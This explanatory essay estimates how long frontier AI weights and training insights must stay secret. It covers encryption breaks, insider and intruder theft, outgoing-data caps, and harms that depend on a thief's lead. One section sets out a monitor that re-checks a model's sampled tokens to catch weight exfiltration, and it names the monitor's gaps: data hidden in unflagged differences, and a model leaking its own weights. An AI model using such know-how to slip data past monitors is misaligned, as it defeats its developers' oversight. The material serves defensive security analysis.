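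Conversations would still need to be secret on every date in the table. Switching encryption protects only future conversations, and nothing can protect those that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Algorithmic insights may or may not still need to be secret on those dates. They are easier to collect than weights, because a message explaining a training technique takes up a few kilobytes and travels over one connection, so a thief needs to break only one key.

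### Decrypting without a quantum computer

Mosca's Z is the time until the encryption fails for any reason, and a quantum computer is only one of them.

A thief who has already recorded the encrypted weights may be able to steal the key. The weights take up terabytes, but an AES-256 key is only 32 bytes long, so the developer can no longer count on spotting a huge transfer. TLS 1.3 limits this risk because the machines make a new key for each session and should delete it afterwards. An intruder therefore has to be inside the system during the transfer or find a key that somebody logged by mistake. Stored files are more exposed because their keys have to last as long as the files do. A stolen key could decrypt a recording within weeks, which makes this route more dangerous for weights than waiting for a quantum computer.

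Secure hardware can fail in a similar way. Some systems keep keys inside a chip that should release them only to approved software. An attacker who extracts the keys through a flaw can decrypt any saved files that those keys protect. The manufacturer's fix would protect only keys made after it.

Old equipment may also use keys that are too short. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan in which 8.4% of the million most popular web domains still accepted 512-bit key exchange, which ordinary computers can break. 92% of those servers used one of two sets of shared parameters, so an attacker could reuse much of the work from one server to the next.

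The public record for factoring RSA numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. *New RSA number factored* equates a key of that size to a 74-bit symmetric key. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help, as he records in *RSA-896* (2026). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips. Eisele reports that the job took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing time on a single chip, which works out to around 1,100 chips.

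Under the standard formula for the best known factoring method, a 1,024-bit key should be about 30 times as hard to factor as the 896-bit one. That would take about 900 chip-years, which 10,000 chips could finish in about a month. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents found ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). But a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit one and would take roughly a trillion chip-years. The September records came from better engineering, and they endanger weights only where a developer or a cloud partner still relies on obsolete keys.

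New mathematics could do more damage. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies haven't published their methods or named the affected systems. They have also tightened security around their most capable models, presumably in part because a thief could use a stolen model to look for the same weaknesses.

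If the discoveries concern elliptic-curve key exchange and somebody turns them into a practical attack within a year, recordings of today's encrypted weights would become readable while the models were still worth stealing. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That suggests they take the weaknesses seriously, although protecting users' conversations would be reason enough to switch sooner.

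In *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) compiled 22 cases of mathematical assumptions behind encryption and related systems. Ten had failed, at ages between 6 and 22 years, and Gupta and Rana estimate that about half survive for 22 years. If the risk were the same every year, an assumption would have a 3.6% chance of failing during the 14 months that weights need to stay secret, and a 61% chance during the 30 years that conversations do. These are rough estimates from a small sample. None of the failures involved factoring or the problem behind elliptic curves, so the risk for those may have been lower. The sample also comes almost entirely from before AI could do mathematical research, so the risk may now be higher.

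### The claim that weights keep their value

Some security vendors think the recording of encrypted weights is among the most serious threats an AI company faces. *Can Your AI Infrastructure Withstand Quantum Decryption?*, a Security Boulevard post by the vendor Gopher Security, argues that ordinary databases change by the second, but a company spends months or years refining a model that then drives its whole business. A thief who gets the model gets what drives that business, "and that value doesn't expire". Since a company can't take back a recording, it has to encrypt its weights today to withstand the computers of the 2030s.

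The post is right about recordings, but its argument is weak where it infers how long a model stays exclusive from how long it stays useful. A company might run the same model for ten years, but if anyone can download an equally good one after nine months, a thief who decrypts the company's copy in year five gains almost nothing. The post partly accounts for this by advising companies to sort their models by shelf life, since one that will be obsolete in three months needs less protection than one that will run for a decade.

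A model finished in December 2026 would be just over three years old in January 2030 and more than seven in 2034. Even if a quantum computer could decrypt its weights on the earlier date, recording them would be worthwhile only if D exceeded three years. D would probably be that long only if nearly every capable developer stopped publishing weights. Even then, powerful states are the thieves most likely to tap international cables and own an early quantum computer, and they tend to have AI laboratories that could catch up on their own.

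The claim is more convincing for a specialised model built on data that nobody else can get. Suppose a drug company trains a model on twenty years of its own unpublished experiments. Better algorithms won't give a rival those results, so D could easily be ten years. In that case the long-lived secret is the data, and the weights need protection because they contain some of it. Old frontier weights may also reveal things about how their developer works, but that is a reason to protect that information rather than the model's capability.

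The claim would also hold for ordinary frontier models if a stolen key or a mathematical breakthrough let the thief decrypt the weights within about a year, since the weights wouldn't have to stay valuable for decades.

### What the replacement costs

Post-quantum key exchange runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. The main standard, ML-KEM, comes from NIST, the US standards agency. ML-KEM hides a secret in a large set of linear equations with small random errors added. Anyone could solve the equations with school algebra if they were exact, but nobody knows a practical way to solve them with the errors, even using a quantum computer.

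In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the family of problems that ML-KEM is based on. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found the attack. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, making it vastly slower than older attacks. Ryan (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The panel expects the attack to be improved soon, but it recommends continuing the switch away from the old systems because a far smaller quantum computer could break them.

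The panel also recommends hybrids, which run an old and a new key exchange side by side and mix the results into one key, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Gupta and Rana calculate that combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve makes a break about 20 times less likely and adds 2.3 kilobytes to each connection. For a two-terabyte model sent over 1,000 connections, that adds 2.3 megabytes, or about a millionth of the transfer.

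Over half of the web traffic that people generate already uses post-quantum encryption, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare that Grover and colleagues cite. Web traffic was easier to switch because browsers and servers negotiate their encryption afresh each time they connect. Grover and colleagues say the switch is harder for SSH and IPsec, which administrators use to copy files between machines and to link whole sites. Developers may well move weights over these connections, so the web traffic figure is a poor measure of how well weights are protected.

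Most of the money therefore goes to finding every old connection and replacing equipment that can't be updated. The NSA warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A developer that wants to protect only its weights has a smaller job, since it can start with the few links that carry them. It can also leave the new signatures until later, because forging a signature in 2032 won't decrypt a file that somebody recorded in 2026.

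## Theft by insiders and intruders

An insider or intruder who copies the weights from the developer's own machines can use them while the model is new, whereas an eavesdropper who records encrypted weights has to wait until he can decrypt them, and by then the model is probably old.

The thief may even have the model before customers do. If a developer held back a model as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4, a thief with a copy running in month 1 would have it about six months before the public. Most defenders couldn't test their own systems against the model in that time.

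### From first access to a running copy

A theft has three stages: getting access to the weights, moving the file out, and setting up the model on the thief's own chips. The table gives rough estimates for a one-terabyte file. The intruder's access times are based on how much effort RAND assumes each kind of attacker can put in. The set-up times are guesses, because there seem to be no published measurements.

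| Stage | Insider | Outside intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting access | No time, if his job provides it | Weeks for a lone professional, months for a criminal group, a year or more for a state agency |
| Moving the file out | 17 minutes, with a fast portable drive | 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or up to years if the developer limits outgoing data |
| Setting up the model | Days to weeks, or about three months if he has no chips | The same |

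State agencies have the longest access times because RAND assumes they put more people and time into better-defended targets. An ordinary operation by a leading agency involves about 100 people for a year, and a top-priority one about 1,000 people for several years.

Access time often doesn't add to a, the model's age when the stolen copy is running, because an intruder can start before the model is finished. If he needs a year to get in and starts on the day the developer finishes the model, he will arrive after a nine-month catch-up time has passed. If he starts a year earlier, he will have access when the model is ready. A slow break-in therefore protects only the models that the developer finishes before the intruder gets in.

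Setting up a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The thief may have to work out how the layers fit together, or adapt the model from the developer's chips to his own. He can do much of this work in advance by practising on an open-weight model of about the same size. A well-prepared insider could probably have a copy running within a month, as in the earlier example.

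### Limits on outgoing data

The developer has the most control over the second stage. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a 2024 proposal to cap the data leaving a model's servers at roughly what customers need. A model's answers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so the machines that hold the weights can work with a slow outside connection.

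Suppose a thief starts copying a one-terabyte file on the day the developer finishes the model. He can use all the permitted traffic, and he can run the copy as soon as it is complete. The catch-up time, D, is nine months.

The last column of the table uses a formula from Brown and colleagues. If the developer has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing a copy that takes T days is

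(1 − p)^T

The table assumes that p is 1%.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy | Thief's lead if he finishes | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 9.0 months | 99% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 8.7 months | 90% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 5.7 months | 37% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years | None | 0.004% |

With a limit of 3.6 gigabytes a day, stealing the weights would take the full nine months. If D were three months, a limit of about 11 gigabytes a day would be low enough, and if D were fourteen months, the limit would have to be about 2.3 gigabytes a day.

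A looser limit can still be useful. At 10 gigabytes a day, the thief loses more than a third of his lead and will probably be caught before he finishes. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. If so, a developer that stops the copying on day 90 has lost little. But they found that compressing the weights can shorten a theft from months to days, so a developer should set its limit well below these figures.

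The more customers the developer has, the higher its limit on outgoing data must be. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service generates ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million such users need 30 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a thief could send out a one-terabyte file in 33 days. A hundred million users need three terabytes a day, which would cut the time to eight hours. Half an hour of speech at 32 kilobits per second takes about 240 times as much data as ten pages of text.

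The limit also has to cover all the developer's sites together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the file. A limit on customer traffic doesn't stop an insider with a portable drive, or a thief who uses the connections over which the developer sends whole models between data centres. Those routes need their own controls, such as a ban on removable drives.

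### Checking the model's answers

A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of a model's weights in the wording of the model's answers. A popular service has to send out a lot of data, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes reducing the share of it that such a thief can use.

A language model uses a random number to pick each token from its list of probabilities. If the developer fixes the seed (the starting value from which the computer generates these numbers), the next token is almost completely determined, provided the server runs the model correctly. A second machine that the thief doesn't control can then repeat the calculation and check whether the server gave the right answer. Checking takes less computing time than generating the answer, because a model typically processes existing text three to ten times as fast as it generates new text.

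The check can't be exact because chips round their arithmetic slightly differently from one run to the next, which occasionally makes an honest server produce a different token. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each token would be in an honest run and flag tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain. A thief can still hide data in the small differences that go unflagged.

In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, this defense left a thief with less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The thief would therefore need at least 200 times as long to copy the weights unnoticed. Copying a one-terabyte model from servers that send out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. The general aim of the research is to stretch covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years.

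Two hundred days is about 6.6 months, so if D were nine months, the thief would still get a lead of 2.4 months. Also limiting outgoing data to 730 gigabytes a day would remove that lead. If D were fourteen months, the limit would have to be 470 gigabytes a day. Both limits are far looser than 3.6 gigabytes, and a text service with over ten million users could work within them.

Verification and a limit on traffic each cover a weakness in the other. A thief who doesn't mind being noticed can ignore verification and send everything as fast as possible, hoping to finish before anyone reacts, and only the limit slows him down. A patient thief can stay within the limit for months, but verification makes his copying either visible or very slow.

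The method's headline figure is based on limited testing. The researchers tried the method only on text models with 3 to 30 billion weights, which are small compared with leading models. It also works only if the second machine is secure, and it wouldn't flag a model that gave away its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

### One stolen model or lasting access

A stolen file is a copy of one model, and it becomes more outdated over time. A thief who keeps his access can copy the next model too, which restarts the count from month 0.

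In the earlier example, an insider gets each new model running a month after it is finished, and his leads overlap for as long as he keeps his access. If a new model is finished every six months and D is nine months, two years of access give him the models from months 0, 6, 12 and 18, which keep him ahead of what he could get legally from month 1 until month 27. The developer cuts off his access in month 24, but his newest copy keeps him ahead for three more months.

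Slow copying greatly reduces the value of lasting access. If each copy takes 200 days, the thief finishes the first in month 6.6, after the developer has completed the next model. He then starts copying that model, which is already a few weeks old. His first three copies give him leads of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.3 months, with long gaps between them. He could restore the lead to 2.4 months by waiting for a new model before starting again, but that would lengthen the gaps.

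Some secret software flaws could give intruders access to many successive models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, cites a 2017 RAND estimate that a flaw someone finds and keeps secret lasts an average of 6.9 years before an outsider discloses it. A developer that finishes two models a year would complete about 14 in that time. The figure is probably too high today because AI models now find such flaws in large numbers. Routine updates may also end an intruder's access by accident.

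RAND's benchmarks for protecting insights include several measures that could end a thief's access even if nobody has detected the thief. A company can grant employees special access rights only for the task at hand and replace hardware at fixed intervals. It can also require staff to take holidays and change duties, since irregularities often show up when the usual person is away. These measures may not prevent the theft of the first model, but they can reduce how many later models are stolen.

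### Using Mythos Preview without its weights

In April 2026 a group used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, but apparently never had the weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, two weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2026), one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

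The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune added that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It had found no sign that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting, which was based on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen.

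This kind of access is faster than stealing weights because intruders don't have to move a file or find chips to run the model. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped the group, since the servers were sending ordinary answers. But Anthropic could end the access by closing the route, which would leave the group with only the answers it had saved.

The group got in partly because it knew something about how Anthropic worked. That knowledge might have helped it find later models too, until Anthropic changed its practices.

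### Why algorithmic insights last longer

Algorithmic insights can also stay useful after the model is out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe "shelf life" as one of the properties that determine an insight's value to a thief. It depends on how soon a better technique replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. They say some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they don't estimate the shelf life of particular techniques.

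A rival who matches a model's capability without discovering the techniques behind it would gain little from stealing its weights, but stealing the techniques could still improve his next model. If he steals a method that cuts the computing needed for training by two-thirds, he reaches any given level of capability about five months sooner, at the growth rate of 12.3 times a year used earlier. If the method stays useful for three years and he trains a new model every six months, six of his models benefit. The insider in the worked example gets a longer lead of eight months from stolen weights, but only once.

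RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A thief who had learned this technique before its publication wouldn't have had a working model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

A thief who steals a training method also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. A criminal group would therefore usually prefer the weights, unless it could sell the method to a company or a state. Methods for improving a finished model are an exception, because they tend to require few of these resources. A small team could use one on an open-weight model, and if the method then spread, D would shorten for everybody.

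### How people carry insights out

RAND's study lists 44 ways to steal insights, and 38 of them come from its earlier list for weights. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing information out of current employees in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside
- looking over somebody's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

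Five of the six depend on what people know, discuss or have on their screens. A researcher can't memorise a trillion weights but can remember which training methods worked and which failed. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the central idea of the Transformer is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such an idea might take up five kilobytes when written down, so no practical limit on outgoing data would stop it.

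People may give away an insight without knowing that it is secret. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences, and a spy can ask questions that sound like ordinary professional interest. RAND notes that former employees may also not recognise which parts of their knowledge belong to the company.

Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, chat messages, meeting notes and employees' laptops. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may show an employee methods from a project they have no permission to see. RAND's main recommendation is to divide the information so that each person knows only what they need. That is hard in AI research because researchers often have to combine ideas from several projects.

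The study's rankings come from the judgement of 20 experts. They considered approaches to people the most serious threat, and they thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. Most of the experts worked in security and only one listed AI research as a speciality, so they probably know more about how spies work than about which AI techniques are worth stealing.

### The Google case and other insiders

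The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Meanwhile, he was arranging a job at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another.

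Ding took information about how Google builds the computers that train and run its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. It doesn't mention model weights. The Wire China reports that he uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and that prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among them.

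Google's security staff noticed nothing until early December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, and then saw only 66 of the files. An investigator questioned Ding by video call while he was in China, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. Google discovered the rest about three weeks later, after somebody outside the company told it that Ding had presented his start-up at an investor event in Beijing.

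Google had the records it needed to catch Ding. Its software logged about six million uploads and downloads a day, but Ding had copied the text in a way that removed the labels the monitoring system checked for. An intern scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, and Google did not notice that his badge and laptop were in different countries.

The files' value to him is less clear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anybody, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. One investment firm had turned down his first start-up because the pitch gave too little technical detail. This fits RAND's point that a stolen method is of limited use without the people and equipment to apply it.

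Ding also seems to have understood the difference between files and knowledge. When the chairman of the first start-up asked whether a Google library was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after someone left the job.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, the judge overturned the seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He also found that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360 reported. Ding's sentence was one day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and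 the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Ding was clumsy and still went unnoticed for 19 months, so a careful thief might last longer. In that time, an insider who copied the weights of a new model every six months would have taken four models and could have used each while it was new. But Ding's case is better evidence about the theft of insights than about the theft of weights, because his documents were tiny compared with a file of weights, and Google might have noticed a transfer of several terabytes much sooner.

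The other recent insider case is the charge that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. It also concerns conversations rather than a model file, and the alleged method matches one of the six that RAND added to its list. Known cases probably make insiders look easier to catch than they are, because insiders who were never caught don't appear in court records.

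## Which harms turn on weeks, months or years of secrecy

How much a thief can do with a few months' lead depends on why he wants the model. A criminal looking for software flaws has to find them before others fix them. A terrorist who wants to make a pathogen faces defences that take years to build. A state may want the lead itself, to match a rival or to speed up its own AI research. D and H both vary by harm, so the confidentiality horizon does too.

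### Cyberattack

The thief would be a criminal group or a state's hackers. An attack that relies on a software flaw stops working once a machine's owner installs a fix, so H matters as well as D. H has to cover finding each flaw, telling the software's maintainers, writing a fix and getting it onto users' machines. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed ones. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking, plus one to four months before release, gives a D of about 5 to 11 months.

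Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Within about a month, the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

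Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and the work there went much more slowly. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found 91% were real, though only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

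The backlog was still there when the project was nearly five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still under 2% of the findings. Anthropic had reported another 2,096 flaws that nobody had confirmed as fixed. Maintainers would need over four years to deal with these at the ledger's rate of about 40 fixes a month, or about two years at the dashboard's rate.

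In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details. But the backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

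Companies that fix their own code are much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to fix over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so the speed came from having staff who could change the code themselves.

### From a published fix to a safe machine

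Publishing a fix can raise the risk of attack for a while, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. In Epoch AI's experiments on Firefox, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to turn published fixes into an attack on each new release. Its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox ships updates every week, so a fix can be public for days before users receive it.

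The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in late October. Keeping source code private doesn't fully prevent such attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and it built 8 complete attacks, the same number it built from 18 Firefox fixes.

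H therefore has to run until users have installed the fix, and many organisations are slow to do so. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises a survey of 13,000 organisations in which the median time to fully fix a detected flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be used by attackers, down from 38%. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted research by attackers, so AI can't explain the decline.

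These figures give a rough estimate of H for a single flaw. Suppose defenders get the model a month after the developer finishes it and find the flaw at once. A browser company that takes two weeks to write a fix (Anthropic's average for serious flaws) and a week to ship it would protect its users about seven weeks after the developer finished the model. A company that relies on somebody else's software might wait 90 days for the fix, the usual limit before researchers disclose a flaw, and then take the median 43 days to install it. That gives an H of about five and a half months, close to the lower end of D. These estimates are on the short side, because defenders need time to search a large body of code and half of all fixes take more than 43 days to install.

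Months of secrecy are probably not enough for hospitals. For *Patching Up*, Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three makers of medical devices. They found updating so laborious and costly that they doubt conventional patching can work in the sector without overwhelming it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

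If a hospital can't install the fixes before a free model arrives, D sets the horizon and secrecy only postpones the danger. The hospital can still use the time to add protections that don't depend on any one fix. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logins that need more than a password, and detailed logs that help staff spot an intruder. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, during which Axios says selected security partners had controlled access. Two weeks was too short even for the median organisation to install one fix.

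There is little public sign of the harm so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Yet by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But the lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a careful intruder may stay hidden for much longer than a month. Defenders have benefited too, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

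### Biological weapons

The thief might be a terrorist group that wants expert help, or a criminal who sells the file to one. Many of the defences are only partly in place. Toner lists better disease monitoring, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly expand production of vaccines and treatments. Most of these would take years, so H is probably longer than D and D sets the horizon.

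The little evidence available doesn't show that free models lag further behind in biology than in hacking, though a longer lag in biology would help. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in both fields. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. This is one evaluation of one model, and a good score on biology tasks doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

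Developers can try to lengthen the lag by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But a filter tested on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter a lot, and they say developers often don't publish enough detail to compare methods.

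Filtering a subject out of a model's training data gives protection that survives some retraining, because a model that has never seen the subject is harder to teach from a few examples than one that has learned to refuse questions about it. The protection seems to last better when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they remove a narrow topic. With enough data and training, however, a user can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model. Filtering therefore delays an attacker by the time it takes to collect the missing material and retrain the model, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long that is.

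Even a very good filter lengthens D only if every capable developer uses one, because a terrorist can download whichever model has the knowledge. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Filtering helps more directly when a closed developer does it, because someone who steals the filtered model doesn't get the knowledge.

A lack of chips might delay a small group, since a lone attacker may not have the 13 or more processors needed to run a terabyte model. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year or less. For someone with only a home computer, the relevant D is the later date when one of these smaller models catches up, and stealing the full-size model would be of little use to him before then.

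One successful misuse could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a short lead matters more here than for most hacking. Suppose, for illustration, that a group with the model has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a mass-casualty attack. An eight-month lead then adds about 0.8 percentage points to the risk of an attack. If the thief posts the weights online, many more people have the capability during those months, and the added risk could be several times higher. The horizon is still D, about 3 to 14 months by the general estimates, and possibly longer if filtering becomes widespread.

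### Rivalry between states

Here the thief would be an intelligence agency. The victim can't patch away a rival's equal capability, so D sets the horizon again.

For China, D is short at present. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI as a threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. This limits what China gains from theft, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the Chinese government could have them before anyone else can download them. A state without such developers, such as North Korea, has to wait for the public release, so it gains more months by stealing.

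An eight-month lead is worth less to a state that is short of chips. If it has a tenth of its rival's chips, it can run about a tenth as many copies of the model, so in eight months it gets as much work from the model as its rival gets in about three and a half weeks. It couldn't put the model into every office and factory before the lead ended, but it would still avoid a training run that might have occupied its best chips for about three months.

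Spying and hacking need far fewer copies of a model. Ord cites an estimate that even 1% of the chips used to train a frontier model could run tens of thousands of copies. An agency could use them to search foreign software for flaws and save the best flaws for later. Some might still be exploitable years after the stolen model was out of date. So a few months of equal capability probably help one state's spies more than they change the balance between two states.

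Theft by states is nevertheless what many experts want to stop first. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank measures for improving AI security. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, but it wasn't among the most cost-effective measures. A shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. The ranking doesn't separate theft from sabotage, or show how many months of secrecy the experts thought were worth having.

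### AI that speeds up AI research

A stolen model may help the thief build the next one. In that case the thief keeps part of the gain after month D, in the form of research completed during the lead. The likely thief is a state with good laboratories, or a company working with such a state, since a criminal group could do little with faster AI research.

The best-known account of this danger is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with a separate security forecast. In it, a leading American company has a model in early 2027 that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The company's security cannot stop a determined state, and Chinese spies steal the weights in February. They had considered stealing an earlier model but worried that the theft would prompt the company to tighten its security before it had built a better model.

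It is possible to estimate roughly what such a theft would be worth. Better algorithms are only part of progress, and a model that speeds up research doesn't directly give a laboratory more chips. At the rates used earlier, a threefold yearly gain from better methods and 4.1-fold growth in computing, algorithms account for 44% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If a stolen model makes algorithmic research s times as fast, total progress is

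0.56 + 0.44s

times as fast as before. The table shows what a thief gains from an eight-month lead, measured in months of progress at the old pace. It assumes that his computing grows as fast as the leaders' and that his own models give him no speed-up.

| Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of total progress | Extra progress from an eight-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times normal | 1.04 times | 11 days |
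| 1.85 times normal | 1.37 times | 3 months |
| 3 times normal | 1.88 times | 7 months |

The figure of 1.85 comes from a generous reading of OpenAI's data. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks they were given in October without human help, up from 23% in March. If the agents could take over 46% of all research work and do it instantly, people would have 54% left and would finish 1.85 times as fast.

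The real speed-up is probably lower, because staff choose which tasks to hand over, somebody has to check the results, and large experiments still take as long to run. The agents also performed unevenly, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers.

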